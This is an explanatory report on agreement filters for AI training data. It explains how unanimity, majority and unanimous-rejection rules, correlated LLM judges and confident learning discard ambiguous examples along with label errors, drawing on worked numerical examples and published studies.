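# Consensus filtering and the loss of ambiguous training examples

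## Agreement filters, ambiguous examples and why evaluators disagree

Consensus filtering cleans AI training data by keeping only the examples on which several evaluators agree closely enough. An evaluator can be a human annotator, a large language model (LLM) acting as a judge, a reward model (a model trained to score responses), or one of several answers sampled from a single model. The rule that decides which examples stay is called an agreement filter. Developers use agreement filters to remove mistakes, and they work up to a point. But the filters also remove examples on which careful, well-informed people give different answers, because mistakes and ambiguous examples can both produce split verdicts.

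### Generate, judge, filter, train

Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model has written, needs this kind of cleaning more than most data because a model can write examples far faster than people can read them. Usually, a model generates candidates, such as questions with answers, and one or more evaluators judge them. A filter drops the ones that fail, and the developer trains a model on the rest. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), which applies this method to German law, describes generate-then-filter as standard. A model wrote question-and-answer pairs from statutes at four levels of difficulty, and an LLM reviewer checked them using only the statute text. Of 31,777 candidates, 23,905 passed. The reviewer could discard pairs but could not add new kinds of question, so any variety in the final dataset had to come from the generation step and pass the review.

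*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) observes that rejection is usually final in four software frameworks for synthetic data, all of which combine generation, scoring and filtering. Safety training can follow the same sequence. In deliberative alignment, which teaches models to reason about safety policies before they respond, a model writes reasoning and responses with the relevant policy in view. A reward model then filters the results, and the developer fine-tunes on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

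Only some filters in such a pipeline depend on agreement between judges. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a single judge model to score each instruction and answer from 1 to 5 and keeps those with a 4 or a 5, without checking whether a second judge would agree. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) has a panel of several LLMs independently label each example safe or unsafe, and discards any example without a majority verdict. It also discards examples whose original label contradicts the panel's verdict, if the panel's confidence is above a set threshold.

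### Why agreement stands in for correctness

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that a developer who already had the right answer to every question would not need evaluators. Without an answer key, agreement is attractive because anyone with more than one verdict per example can compute it.

There is also a decent statistical argument for it. Suppose three evaluators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three will be right in 51.2% of cases and all three wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is correct more than 98% of the time. That is a large improvement on any one of them. (It costs nearly half the data, even though every question in this imagined set has a clear answer.)

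The 98% figure holds only if the errors are independent. LLM judges built from similar data may well share blind spots, and human annotators can misunderstand a concept or an unclear instruction in the same way. Drawing on measurement theory, Harvey and colleagues treat agreement as evidence of reliability, meaning that repeating the measurement would give the same result. They distinguish this from validity, meaning that the result is correct.

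The calculation also assumes that each question has one right answer. So does a long tradition of statistical models for combining votes, which Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. In these models, every item has a single hidden true label and every annotator has a personal pattern of errors, and the procedure estimates both from the votes. If ten people split 6 to 4, the model has to count at least four of them as wrong. Assuming one right answer is sensible for many tasks, but the model cannot test that assumption, however many votes it uses.

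### Five causes of disagreement

Evaluators may give different verdicts on the same example for at least five reasons:

1. One evaluator slips. An annotator at the end of a long shift marks a friendly comment as toxic because it contains a swear word.
2. The question is hard but has one right answer. A chatbot recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers, for an unrelated problem in group theory, and only some annotators notice.
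3. Information is missing. A post contains a slur that the group it targets has reclaimed, and the annotator cannot see who wrote the post.
4. The wording has two readings. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", an annotator who has to label names may take Berlin for a place or for a government.
5. Values differ. Asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one chatbot response rejects the idea and another lists methods, and annotators disagree about which response is better.

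The slur and Berlin examples come from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026). The sieve and pet examples come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examines cases where annotators disagreed about which of two chatbot responses was better.

Adding evaluators corrects a tired annotator's slip, since the others outvote it. So does having the same annotator label the item again. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers rarely ask for this second label, although it could help separate random error from differences of opinion. Annotators should mostly correct their slips on the second pass but keep the labels they believe in. The same check is possible with LLMs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measures a single judge's consistency with itself separately from the agreement among different judges, in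 a setting with no answer key.

On hard questions, adding evaluators of the same ability can make a majority vote less accurate. If each evaluator has only a 40% chance of choosing the right answer to a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time and a majority of eleven about 25%. Expertise helps, as does a conversation in which the one person who noticed a detail can show it to the rest. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) put crowdworkers who had disagreed into small groups to discuss whether a product review was sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. After two rounds of discussion, each worker could pick either answer or declare the case irresolvable. Some disputes ended as soon as someone pointed to an overlooked phrase. Disputes that workers attributed to taste,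 a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text were less likely to end in agreement.

Discussion helps little when evaluators lack the fact that would settle the question. If the label depends on who wrote a post and annotators can't see the author, a hundred of them will give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides but still won't be able to determine the right label. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) therefore gathers more context for items that leave individual evaluators unsure, and organises deliberation for items on which evaluators are confident but disagree. When the data can't answer a question, the wrong remedy can harm workers without resolving the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a case in which annotation managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers.

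When instructions can be read two ways, the developer can rewrite them. For example, a guideline that city names count as organisations when they refer to a government settles the Berlin case. But sometimes the ambiguity is in the example itself. In one prompt from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes being a server, in character, while the other displays a command prompt, ready for input. If someone rewrote the user's request to make it clear, it would no longer be a sample of how people write to chatbots.

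Taking more care or adding more annotators does not remove disagreements that come from differences in values. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors, which better training and clearer guidelines can often reduce, from legitimate variation in human judgment, which they argue developers cannot and should not eliminate. Disagreements about values can be hard to separate from problems of wording, though. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a policy that requires outputs to encourage freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies this vague phrase has to decide whose idea of brotherhood counts. A company may be entitled to make that decision, and its annotators can then label consistently, but their personal views will still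 differ.

A contested example is one on which evaluators gave different verdicts, for whatever reason. An ambiguous example is a contested example on which competent and careful evaluators would still differ. A label error is a label that competent evaluators would reject on a second look. Slips and hard questions produce contested examples that are not ambiguous. Missing information, double meanings and differences of value produce ambiguous ones, at least until someone supplies the missing fact or settles the rule. A filter that only counts votes can't separate ambiguous examples from other contested ones, because both can produce the same two-to-one split.

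### The other meaning of "ambiguous"

Some research on training data uses "ambiguous" in a different sense. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to examples for which the model's probability of the correct label varies widely during training. Training usually runs through the whole dataset several times, and researchers can record this probability after each pass. If the probabilities for one example over six passes are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, their average is 0.55 and their standard deviation is about 0.26. Another example might stay at 0.55 after every pass, with the same average but a standard deviation of zero. Only the first is "ambiguous" in this sense. This report will call it a high-variability example, because the property concerns a particular model's training run and involves no human opinion beyond the label.

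High variability and disagreement among people can each occur without the other. In one sentence from the dataset that Swayamdipta and colleagues used, a dog runs up to Leslie and away from Lawrence because somebody "had soap for the dog to take a bath". People will readily say that Lawrence had the soap, yet the example falls in the high-variability group. A model could also show low variability on a question that divides people evenly, if it settled early at a probability near one half and stayed there.

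Still, the properties are related. When Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their measures with human agreement, the average probability tracked agreement, and variability added little once the average was known. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) likewise connects low average probability with disagreement among annotators. Human disagreement therefore shows up in training, but mostly in the average probability rather than in the variability that defines "ambiguous" examples. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) takes the finding that high-variability examples help a model on unfamiliar data as further evidence that human uncertainty is good for learning. That inference requires high-variability examples to be mostly the ones people disagree about, but the two groups overlap only in part.

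A similar caution applies to disagreement among LLM judges and the uncertainty of a single LLM. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that LLMs disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about, so disagreement among LLM judges is a useful hint that people would disagree too. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), on content moderation, finds that a model's uncertainty does not fully match human uncertainty and that models sometimes predicted labels no annotator had chosen.

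### Soft labels and calibration

Suppose ten evaluators consider a request that reasonable people disagree about answering. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user wants concepts for a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. Seven evaluators think an AI system should answer and three think it should decline. The annotator distribution is the share of evaluators who would give each label, here 70% and 30%. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) represents the share of positive verdicts as a probability p, with variance p(1 − p). The variance here is 0.21, compared with 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. However, ten votes are a small sample. Even assuming the ten evaluators resemble the wider population, a 7 to 3 result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to about 90%.

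A developer can do several things with this example. A unanimity rule drops it. A majority vote keeps it with the label "answer", exactly as if the vote had been 10 to 0. The remaining option is a soft label, a training target that records the distribution itself. If q is the probability that the model gives to "answer", the usual training loss (cross-entropy) becomes

$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

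which is smallest at q = 0.7. With the majority label the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty on a question that split the people who judged it.

A model is usually called calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, but the term can also mean that its confidence matches the share of evaluators who would agree with its answer. These two measures can conflict on contested examples. Suppose every example in a test splits evaluators 7 to 3, and answers are scored against the majority label. A model that always gives the majority answer 70% confidence matches the evaluators perfectly, but because it is also scored as right every time, it looks badly underconfident by the usual measure. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* calls calibration to the human majority problematic in theory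 and in practice when people inherently disagree, and this example shows why. The size of the split also affects how much an error matters. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) remark that either classification is defensible if annotators divide 6 to 4 over whether a comment is toxic, while a wrong answer on a 10 to 0 case is a clear failure.

Suppose an agreement filter rejects 2,000 of 10,000 examples. The developer then has to work out which of the 2,000 are mistakes and what a model loses without the others. If nearly all are label errors, the filter has worked as intended, but if most are ambiguous, the model will train on questions that are more clear-cut than those it is later given.

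An ordinary test may not reveal the difference, because developers often test on a held-out part of the dataset. If they set it aside after filtering, it lacks the same kinds of example as the training data. A more demanding check uses out-of-distribution data, which Swayamdipta and colleagues define as test data collected independently of the original dataset. For a toxicity classifier trained on comments from one news site, more comments from that site would be in-distribution, while chat messages another team gathered from an online game would be out-of-distribution.

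## Voting rules for several judges and what each one discards

An agreement filter's method of combining several verdicts into one decision determines which examples it rejects. Most filters use a version of one of three rules. A unanimity rule keeps an example only if every judge gives the same verdict. A majority rule keeps the example with the label most judges chose. A unanimous-rejection rule starts from examples that already have labels and removes one only if every judge thinks its label is wrong.

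Suppose someone has labelled a chatbot reply "safe", and one of three judges agrees while the other two call it unsafe. The unanimity rule discards the reply. The majority rule keeps it but changes the label to "unsafe". The unanimous-rejection rule keeps it as "safe" because one judge agreed with the label.

### Opposite meanings of "consensus filter"

Researchers use the term "consensus filter" for rules that treat contested examples in opposite ways. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999), the filter removes an example only if every judge rejects it. Many LLM pipelines keep an example only if every judge approves it. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), for instance, gives each of two LLM judges a veto. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, "consensus" means only a majority. Anyone who reads that a dataset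 went through a consensus filter has to look up which rule the developer used.

The choice of voting rule matters a great deal even if the judges are good. Suppose again that three judges make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, on correct and wrong labels alike, and that some examples are so ambiguous that each judge has a 50% chance of approving the label.

| Rule | Correct labels discarded | Wrong labels kept | Evenly balanced examples kept |
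|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only if all three approve | 48.8% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Keep if at least two approve | 10.4% | 10.4% | 50% |
| Remove only if all three reject | 0.8% | 48.8% | 87.5% |

Requiring rejection from everyone reverses the costs of requiring approval from everyone, and it keeps seven times as many of the evenly balanced examples. (The middle row uses the majority to filter. If the majority instead chooses the label, every example stays, as long as there are two possible labels and an odd number of judges.)

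### Brodley and Friedl's experiments

Brodley and Friedl used ordinary classifiers as judges. They divided a training set into four parts, trained three different learning algorithms on three of the parts, and had the resulting classifiers label the fourth. They repeated this for each part, so every example received three predictions from classifiers that had not trained on it. Each prediction that differed from the example's label counted as a vote against the example. The majority filter removed examples with at least two votes against them, and the consensus filter removed only those with three.

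They tested this on five datasets: land cover seen from satellites, credit applications, two sets of outdoor images, and the severity of bushfires. To create known errors, they swapped labels between classes that experts considered easy to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, at rates from 0 to 40%. Only some classes were easy to confuse with another, so a rate of 20% corrupted about 14% of the land-cover training labels. They left the test labels unchanged.

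On the land-cover data, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, was 87.3% accurate before any corruption and 76.5% at the 20% rate. Majority filtering raised that to 85.0% and consensus filtering to 82.8%. The majority filter discarded 20% of the uncorrupted examples and missed 18% of the corrupted ones. The consensus filter discarded 7% of the uncorrupted examples but missed 42% of the corrupted ones, and at the 40% rate it missed 66%.

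Brodley and Friedl conclude that consensus filters suit scarce data and majority filters suit abundant data. In their five datasets, keeping mislabeled examples did more damage than discarding good ones, and filtering improved accuracy at noise levels of up to 30%. These results support filtering, and fairly aggressive filtering when many labels are wrong.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ambiguous examples. The swapped labels were deliberately introduced errors, and the land-cover sites came from places where three published maps agreed, which cover only about a fifth of the Earth's land surface. So a kind of unanimity rule had filtered the land-cover data before the experiment began.

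The bushfire data are closer to the problem of ambiguity. Each day has a label from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire), and Brodley and Friedl call such rankings necessarily subjective. With no errors added, the majority filter cut the days with a fire from 972 to about 49, while keeping 84% of the days without one. A decision tree trained on the filtered data was more accurate than one trained on everything, at 70.6% against 62.0%. But roughly 70% of the days had no fire, so a model that always predicted "no fire" would have scored about as well, and overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of the fire days.

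The consensus filter also flagged most of the fire days. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements could not separate the severity levels, or that the labels were too subjective for any filter to be accurate. A unanimous-rejection rule keeps an unusual example only if at least one judge can recognise it, so Brodley and Friedl wanted algorithms with different biases.

### How much a unanimity rule keeps

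For two possible labels, it is easy to work out how many examples a unanimity rule keeps. If each of *m* independent judges says yes with probability *p*, they all say yes with probability *p* multiplied by itself *m* times, and they all say no with probability 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *m* times. The share of such examples that the rule keeps is therefore

$$p^m + (1-p)^m$$

| Chance that a judge says yes | Kept with three judges | Kept with five judges |
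|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 700 are clear (*p* = 0.95), 200 lean one way (*p* = 0.7) and 100 divide judges evenly (*p* = 0.5). If three judges must all agree, the filter keeps about 600 of the clear examples, 74 of the leaning ones and 25 of the evenly divided ones. The less clear examples shrink from 30% of the data to 14%. With five judges they shrink to 7%, so adding judges under this rule makes the dataset less representative.

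The filter rejects 301 examples, and about 100 of these are clear ones rejected because of a stray vote. The rejects are therefore a mixture of clear and ambiguous examples, even in this simple case with no label errors.

The less clear examples that survive are also misleading. About five of the 74 leaning examples carry the label that most judges would reject, and the 25 evenly divided ones were labeled by chance. All of them go into training marked as unanimous, which affects the confidence a model learns.

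A majority rule would keep all 1,000 examples, but it would give some of them the less popular label. With three judges, this would happen to about 43 of the 200 leaning examples and about five of the 700 clear ones.

LLM judges seem to split mostly on borderline material, as the formula assumes. In *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026), a paper on synthetic dialogue, three LLM judges accepted or rejected items that also had a numerical score. They unanimously accepted 91% of items scoring above 0.7 and unanimously rejected 96% of items scoring below 0.2. Disagreements were concentrated between those scores.

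In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs 20,000 pairs of an accounting rule and a passage from a company's financial statements. The LLMs judged whether the passage complied with the rule, failed to comply, or fell outside it. They were unanimous on 55.8% of pairs, split two to one on 44.0%, and split three ways on 0.2%. One stage of the project's training uses only the unanimous pairs, which leaves out the other 44.2%.

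Junior analysts labelled the pairs on which the LLMs disagreed and marked 10.3% of them as compliant. The LLMs marked 4.9% of the unanimous pairs as compliant. If these rates are comparable, a unanimity rule would discard 44% of the dataset but about 62% of its compliant passages, the rarest class. I don't think they are quite comparable, because the first rate comes from human labels and the second from LLM labels.

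A majority of the LLMs labeled only about 325 of the split pairs compliant, while the analysts found about 910. The LLMs may also have missed compliant passages among the unanimous pairs, which the analysts did not check.

Majority voting was a poor fallback on the split pairs. It scored 67.1% on weighted F1 (an accuracy-like measure that accounts for each class) against the analysts' labels, while the best single LLM scored 71.3%. Three analysts also labelled the same 161 split pairs, and all three agreed on only 81. That sample overrepresents three-way LLM splits, so it probably overstates how hard the rejected pairs are.

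### Judges that make the same mistakes

The retention formula assumes independent judges, but LLMs are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each LLM had to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if its answer differed from the most common human answer.

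Kohli then measured how strongly each two judges' errors went together, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and three judges are worth about 1.7. At this level of correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

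A unanimity rule rejects fewer examples when the judges' votes are correlated. With three judges and two labels, the share kept becomes 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − φ), where φ is now the correlation between the judges' votes on examples of the same kind. (When three judges split, two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance of a split is half the expected number of disagreeing pairs.) If φ is 0.39, a value borrowed from Kohli for illustration, the filter would keep about 639 clear examples, 123 leaning ones and 54 evenly divided ones from the dataset of 1,000. Rejections fall from 301 to about 183, and the leaning and evenly divided examples make up 22% of those kept instead of 14%.

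The extra examples survive only because the judges tend to give the same answers, even when those answers are wrong. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On 51 items, none of the nine gave the most common human answer. Of these, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 the most common answer came from fewer than half the people. Some of these "errors" are therefore ambiguous examples on which the LLMs happened to lean the same way. Disagreement among the LLMs had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people.

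Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate. In Kohli's panel the family effect was small, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between LLMs and a different kind of automated judge.

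Correlated errors affect unanimous-rejection rules differently. In the earlier table, three independent judges wrongly discard 0.8% of correct labels, but if they all make the same errors, they discard 20%, the same as a single judge. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies this kind of rule to a test for models that handle images and text. It flags a question if every model with a readable answer chose the same option and that option differs from the answer key. This rule flagged 134 of 1,500 questions. The paper calls these only candidates for label errors, because two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance.

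Judges can also share a tendency to approve things, which is a good argument for a stricter rule. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), whose paper shares the title *Beyond Consensus* with Xu and Jurgens's, had 14 LLMs check feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid feedback, while a rule that let any four judges veto an item caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

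Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate how often each model's feedback was valid, and needed human labels to find the best veto threshold. The veto looks less useful for filtering training data. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so out of 1,000 items the veto would remove roughly 23 invalid ones and 42 valid ones.

### Two vetoes in practice

Chang and colleagues' pipeline, PADMÉ, uses a strict rule, with human checks before and after it. The pipeline is meant to produce pairs of customer-service conversations in which an AI agent does better in one than in the other on a stated criterion (friendliness, clarity, or solving the customer's problem). The researchers told the agent to perform at a different level in each conversation, choosing from bad, acceptable and good, and labelled the conversation with the higher level as the better one. Two LLM judges then compared the conversations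 without seeing the instructions, and a pair was kept only if both judges agreed with the label. The researchers made the pairs to test LLM evaluators, but a developer could filter training data in the same way.

On the first attempt, 770 of 1,125 pairs passed. Three human annotators per pair compared the conversations in a sample of 150 first-attempt pairs. The label matched the human majority on 73.3% of the sample, 84.2% of the 114 pairs that passed the first judge, and 84.6% of the 104 that passed both, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first judge. Together the judges rejected 46 pairs, 22 of which had labels that matched the human majority. These 22 included eight of the ten pairs that passed the first judge but not the second.

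To see whether the filter had removed the hard pairs, Chang and colleagues asked annotators to rate their confidence from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). The average was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after, and they infer that filtering did not make the data significantly easier. Agreement among the annotators also barely changed, rising from 0.35 to 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is some evidence that a strict filter need not remove everything difficult, but they estimate that their sample was too small to reliably detect a difference in confidence of less than about 0.2. The ten pairs that the second judge rejected had an average confidence of 1.30, which may or may not be due to chance.

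The survival rates are more concerning. In the human-checked sample, 84% of friendliness pairs passed both judges but only 52% of clarity pairs did, and Chang and colleagues say the filter discards more borderline conversations for clarity. Across the full run, 72% of attempts to contrast bad with good passed, compared with 53% of attempts to contrast bad with acceptable.

Chang and colleagues tried up to two more times to replace each rejected pair, and the final 1,000 pairs contain similar numbers of each contrast. Retrying takes little extra work and can stop a filter from emptying whole categories. However, each replacement had to satisfy the same two judges, so retries restore the number of narrow contrasts but not the kind of pair whose label the judges rejected.

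## Confident learning: removing examples that a model doubts

Confident learning filters examples without a panel of judges. It uses a trained model's probabilities for each possible label to find labels that are probably wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, built the method from older ideas about counting and pruning, and released it as a free software package called cleanlab. The method is an agreement filter with two evaluators, whoever labelled the example and a model trained on other labels in the same dataset.

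### How the method works

The probabilities have to come from a model that did not train on the example, because models can memorise wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image model until it reproduced almost every wrong label in its training data. Between 8% and 58% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, but the trained model's predictions differed from the given labels on at most 1.9% of examples. To avoid this, Northcutt and colleagues divide the data into four parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other three, as Brodley and Friedl did with their classifiers.

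Suppose a dataset has six comments, each labelled "toxic" or "fine". Comment 6 is a plain insult that an annotator marked "fine" by accident. Comment 5 is a sarcastic compliment, and people are split almost evenly on whether it is toxic.

| Comment | Given label | Probability of "toxic" | Probability of "fine" | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | 0.95 | 0.05 | toxic |
| 2 | toxic | 0.85 | 0.15 | not counted |
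| 3 | fine | 0.05 | 0.95 | fine |
| 4 | fine | 0.15 | 0.85 | fine |
| 5 | fine | 0.52 | 0.48 | not counted |
| 6 | fine | 0.92 | 0.08 | toxic |

Each label's threshold is the model's average probability for that label across the examples that carry it. For "toxic" this is (0.95 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.90, and for "fine" it is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.48 + 0.08) / 4 = 0.59. Separate thresholds help when a model is generally more confident about one class than another, for instance because that class is more common.

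An example counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. (If it reaches several thresholds, the highest probability wins.) Comments 2 and 5 reach neither, so they drop out of the count. The remaining four go into a table of given labels against likely true labels, which Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint:

| | Likely toxic | Likely fine |
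|---|---|---|
| Labelled "toxic" | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled "fine" | 1 | 2 |

Normalization then scales each row to add up to the number of examples with that label. Two comments are labelled "toxic", so the first row becomes 2 and 0. Four are labelled "fine" but the second row adds up to three, so it becomes 1.33 and 2.67. Dividing by six turns the counts into shares of the dataset and gives an estimated error rate of 1.33 / 6, or 22%. The true rate is one in six, or 17%. The estimate is too high because scaling assigns comment 5 the same one-in-three chance of being mislabelled as the counted comments labelled "fine".

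Northcutt and colleagues test five rules for deciding what to remove:

1. Simple disagreement removes every example whose most probable label differs from the given one.
2. The confident-joint rule removes the examples that the table counts under a different label.
3. Prune by class takes the estimated number of errors for each given label and removes that many examples, starting with those whose given label is least probable.
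4. Prune by noise rate does this separately for each pair of given and likely labels, starting with the largest gap between the two probabilities.
5. The combined rule removes only what both pruning rules select.

| Rule | Removed from the six comments | Removed if there are 300 comments of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Simple disagreement | 5 and 6 | all 300 like comment 5, all 300 like comment 6 |
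| Confident joint | 6 | all 300 like comment 6 |
| Prune by class | 6 | 100 like comment 5, all 300 like comment 6 |
| Prune by noise rate | 6 | 100 like comment 5, all 300 like comment 6 |
| Combined | 6 | 100 like comment 5, all 300 like comment 6 |

With six comments, the estimate of 1.33 errors rounds down to one, and comment 5 survives every rule except simple disagreement. In the larger dataset the estimate is 400 errors, but only 300 exist, so the last three rules fill the quota with sarcastic compliments. (With only two labels, both pruning rules rank examples in the same order.)

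Whether comment 5 is removed also depends on who labelled it. If that annotator had chosen "toxic", none of the five rules would remove it at either dataset size.

The developer then trains a new model on the remaining examples, giving more weight to classes that lost members. The weight is the estimated number of examples that truly belong to the class, divided by the number of those labeled correctly. For "toxic" this is 3.33 / 2 = 1.67, and for "fine" it is 1. The weights restore the balance between toxic and fine comments but not the balance within a class, since counting obvious insults 1.67 times doesn't replace the missing sarcastic comments.

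### The assumption about errors

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an example's true class. If $y^*$ is the true label, $\tilde y$ the given label and $x$ the example itself, the assumption is

$$p(\tilde y \mid y^*, x) = p(\tilde y \mid y^*)$$

If annotators mark 10% of toxic comments as fine, a death threat and a sarcastic compliment each have a 10% chance of getting the wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues call this assumption reasonable for many datasets, and point out that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The leopard example shows that class matters, but other things can matter too. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors that depend only on class from errors that depend on the particular example,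 as when people mislabel a poor-quality picture more often than a clear one.

Ambiguous examples break the assumption because the chance of each label depends on the particular input, and because they may have no single true label. Suppose 70% of people would find each of 100 comments toxic, and one annotator labels each comment. About 70 will be labelled "toxic" and 30 "fine". A well-trained model gives every comment a probability of about 0.7 for "toxic". If the threshold for "toxic" is 0.7 or lower, the confident joint counts the 30 "fine" labels as errors, and filtering removes those comments. The cleaned dataset then has only "toxic" labels, even though 30% of people would disagree with each one and no annotator made a mistake.

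Real models behave somewhat like this. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* found that annotator disagreement is linked to low model confidence, so contested examples tend to fall towards the part of the ranking that gets pruned.

Northcutt and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the confident joint finds exactly the mislabelled examples. The simplest version of the proof assumes ideal probabilities, where the model's output for each example matches the rates at which annotators give each label to that example's true class. If annotators mark 10% of toxic comments "fine" and 5% of fine comments "toxic", an ideal model gives every toxic comment a 0.90 probability of "toxic" and every fine comment 0.05. Annotators must also give each class its correct label more often than any other label, and give each label to its own class more often than to any other class.

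A second theorem allows the model to be wrong by a different amount on every example, as long as no error moves a probability across its threshold and no example reaches two thresholds. This is much more realistic, but it still doesn't account for comment 5, because the theorem treats a probability of 0.52 as a model error even if exactly 52% of people would call the comment toxic. A developer also can't check the condition directly, because that requires knowing the true labels.

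### Results on deliberately corrupted data

Confident learning performed well in the original experiments. Northcutt and colleagues switched labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tested the trained models on images with their original labels. With 40% of labels wrong, ordinary training gave 60.2% accuracy and training after confident-joint pruning gave 86.7%. The best of seven competing methods reached 84.4%. When the errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes, that method's accuracy fell to 73.6%, while confident learning reached 86.9%.

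With 20% of labels wrong, pruning raised accuracy from 78% to 91%, even though roughly a third of the images it removed had correct labels. Simple disagreement did nearly as well, at about 90%. Discarding some good examples is worthwhile when the dataset contains this many errors. However, the researchers switched labels according to class alone, so their data satisfied the method's assumption by design.

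The researchers also tested confident learning on Amazon product reviews, a dataset with natural errors in which each label is the customer's star rating. They left out two-star and four-star reviews, which are easily confused with one-star and five-star reviews and could inflate the error count. They then built a training set of a million reviews, including many that confident learning had flagged (about a quarter of the set). Pruning about 246,000 reviews raised accuracy from 84.4% to 90.1% in the longest training runs, measured on test reviews that kept their original ratings. This is evidence for filtering, although the training set contained a much higher proportion of flagged reviews than the full dataset, and the researchers had already removed many borderline cases. Some of the flagged reviews were sarcastic, such as a one-star review reading "Just what the world needs, more generic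 r&b."

### What people found when they checked the flags

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, later ran confident learning on ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio, and had crowdworkers check some of the items it flagged. Five workers reviewed each of these items, and each worker chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an item as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. By this standard, 51% of the checked items were errors, averaged across the datasets.

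The 51% figure includes items on which the workers disagreed with one another. The study breaks down the results for 15,313 checked items from nine of the datasets. At least three workers upheld the original label on 51% of these items, and a majority preferred the model's suggestion on 23%. No answer had a majority on 17%. On the remaining 9%, most workers said that both labels or neither applied.

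Contested items were especially common among reviews. Confident learning flagged 1,310 film reviews from the IMDB dataset, whose labels say whether a review is positive or negative. The study counts 725 of them as errors, but a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173. Workers reached no majority on the other 552. A developer who deleted all 1,310 would remove about three contested reviews for every clear label error, along with 585 reviews whose labels the workers upheld.

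Confident learning flagged some correctly labelled images because they were unusual, including a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane and a close-up of part of a sewing machine. A model needs examples like these to recognise aeroplanes and sewing machines from unfamiliar angles.

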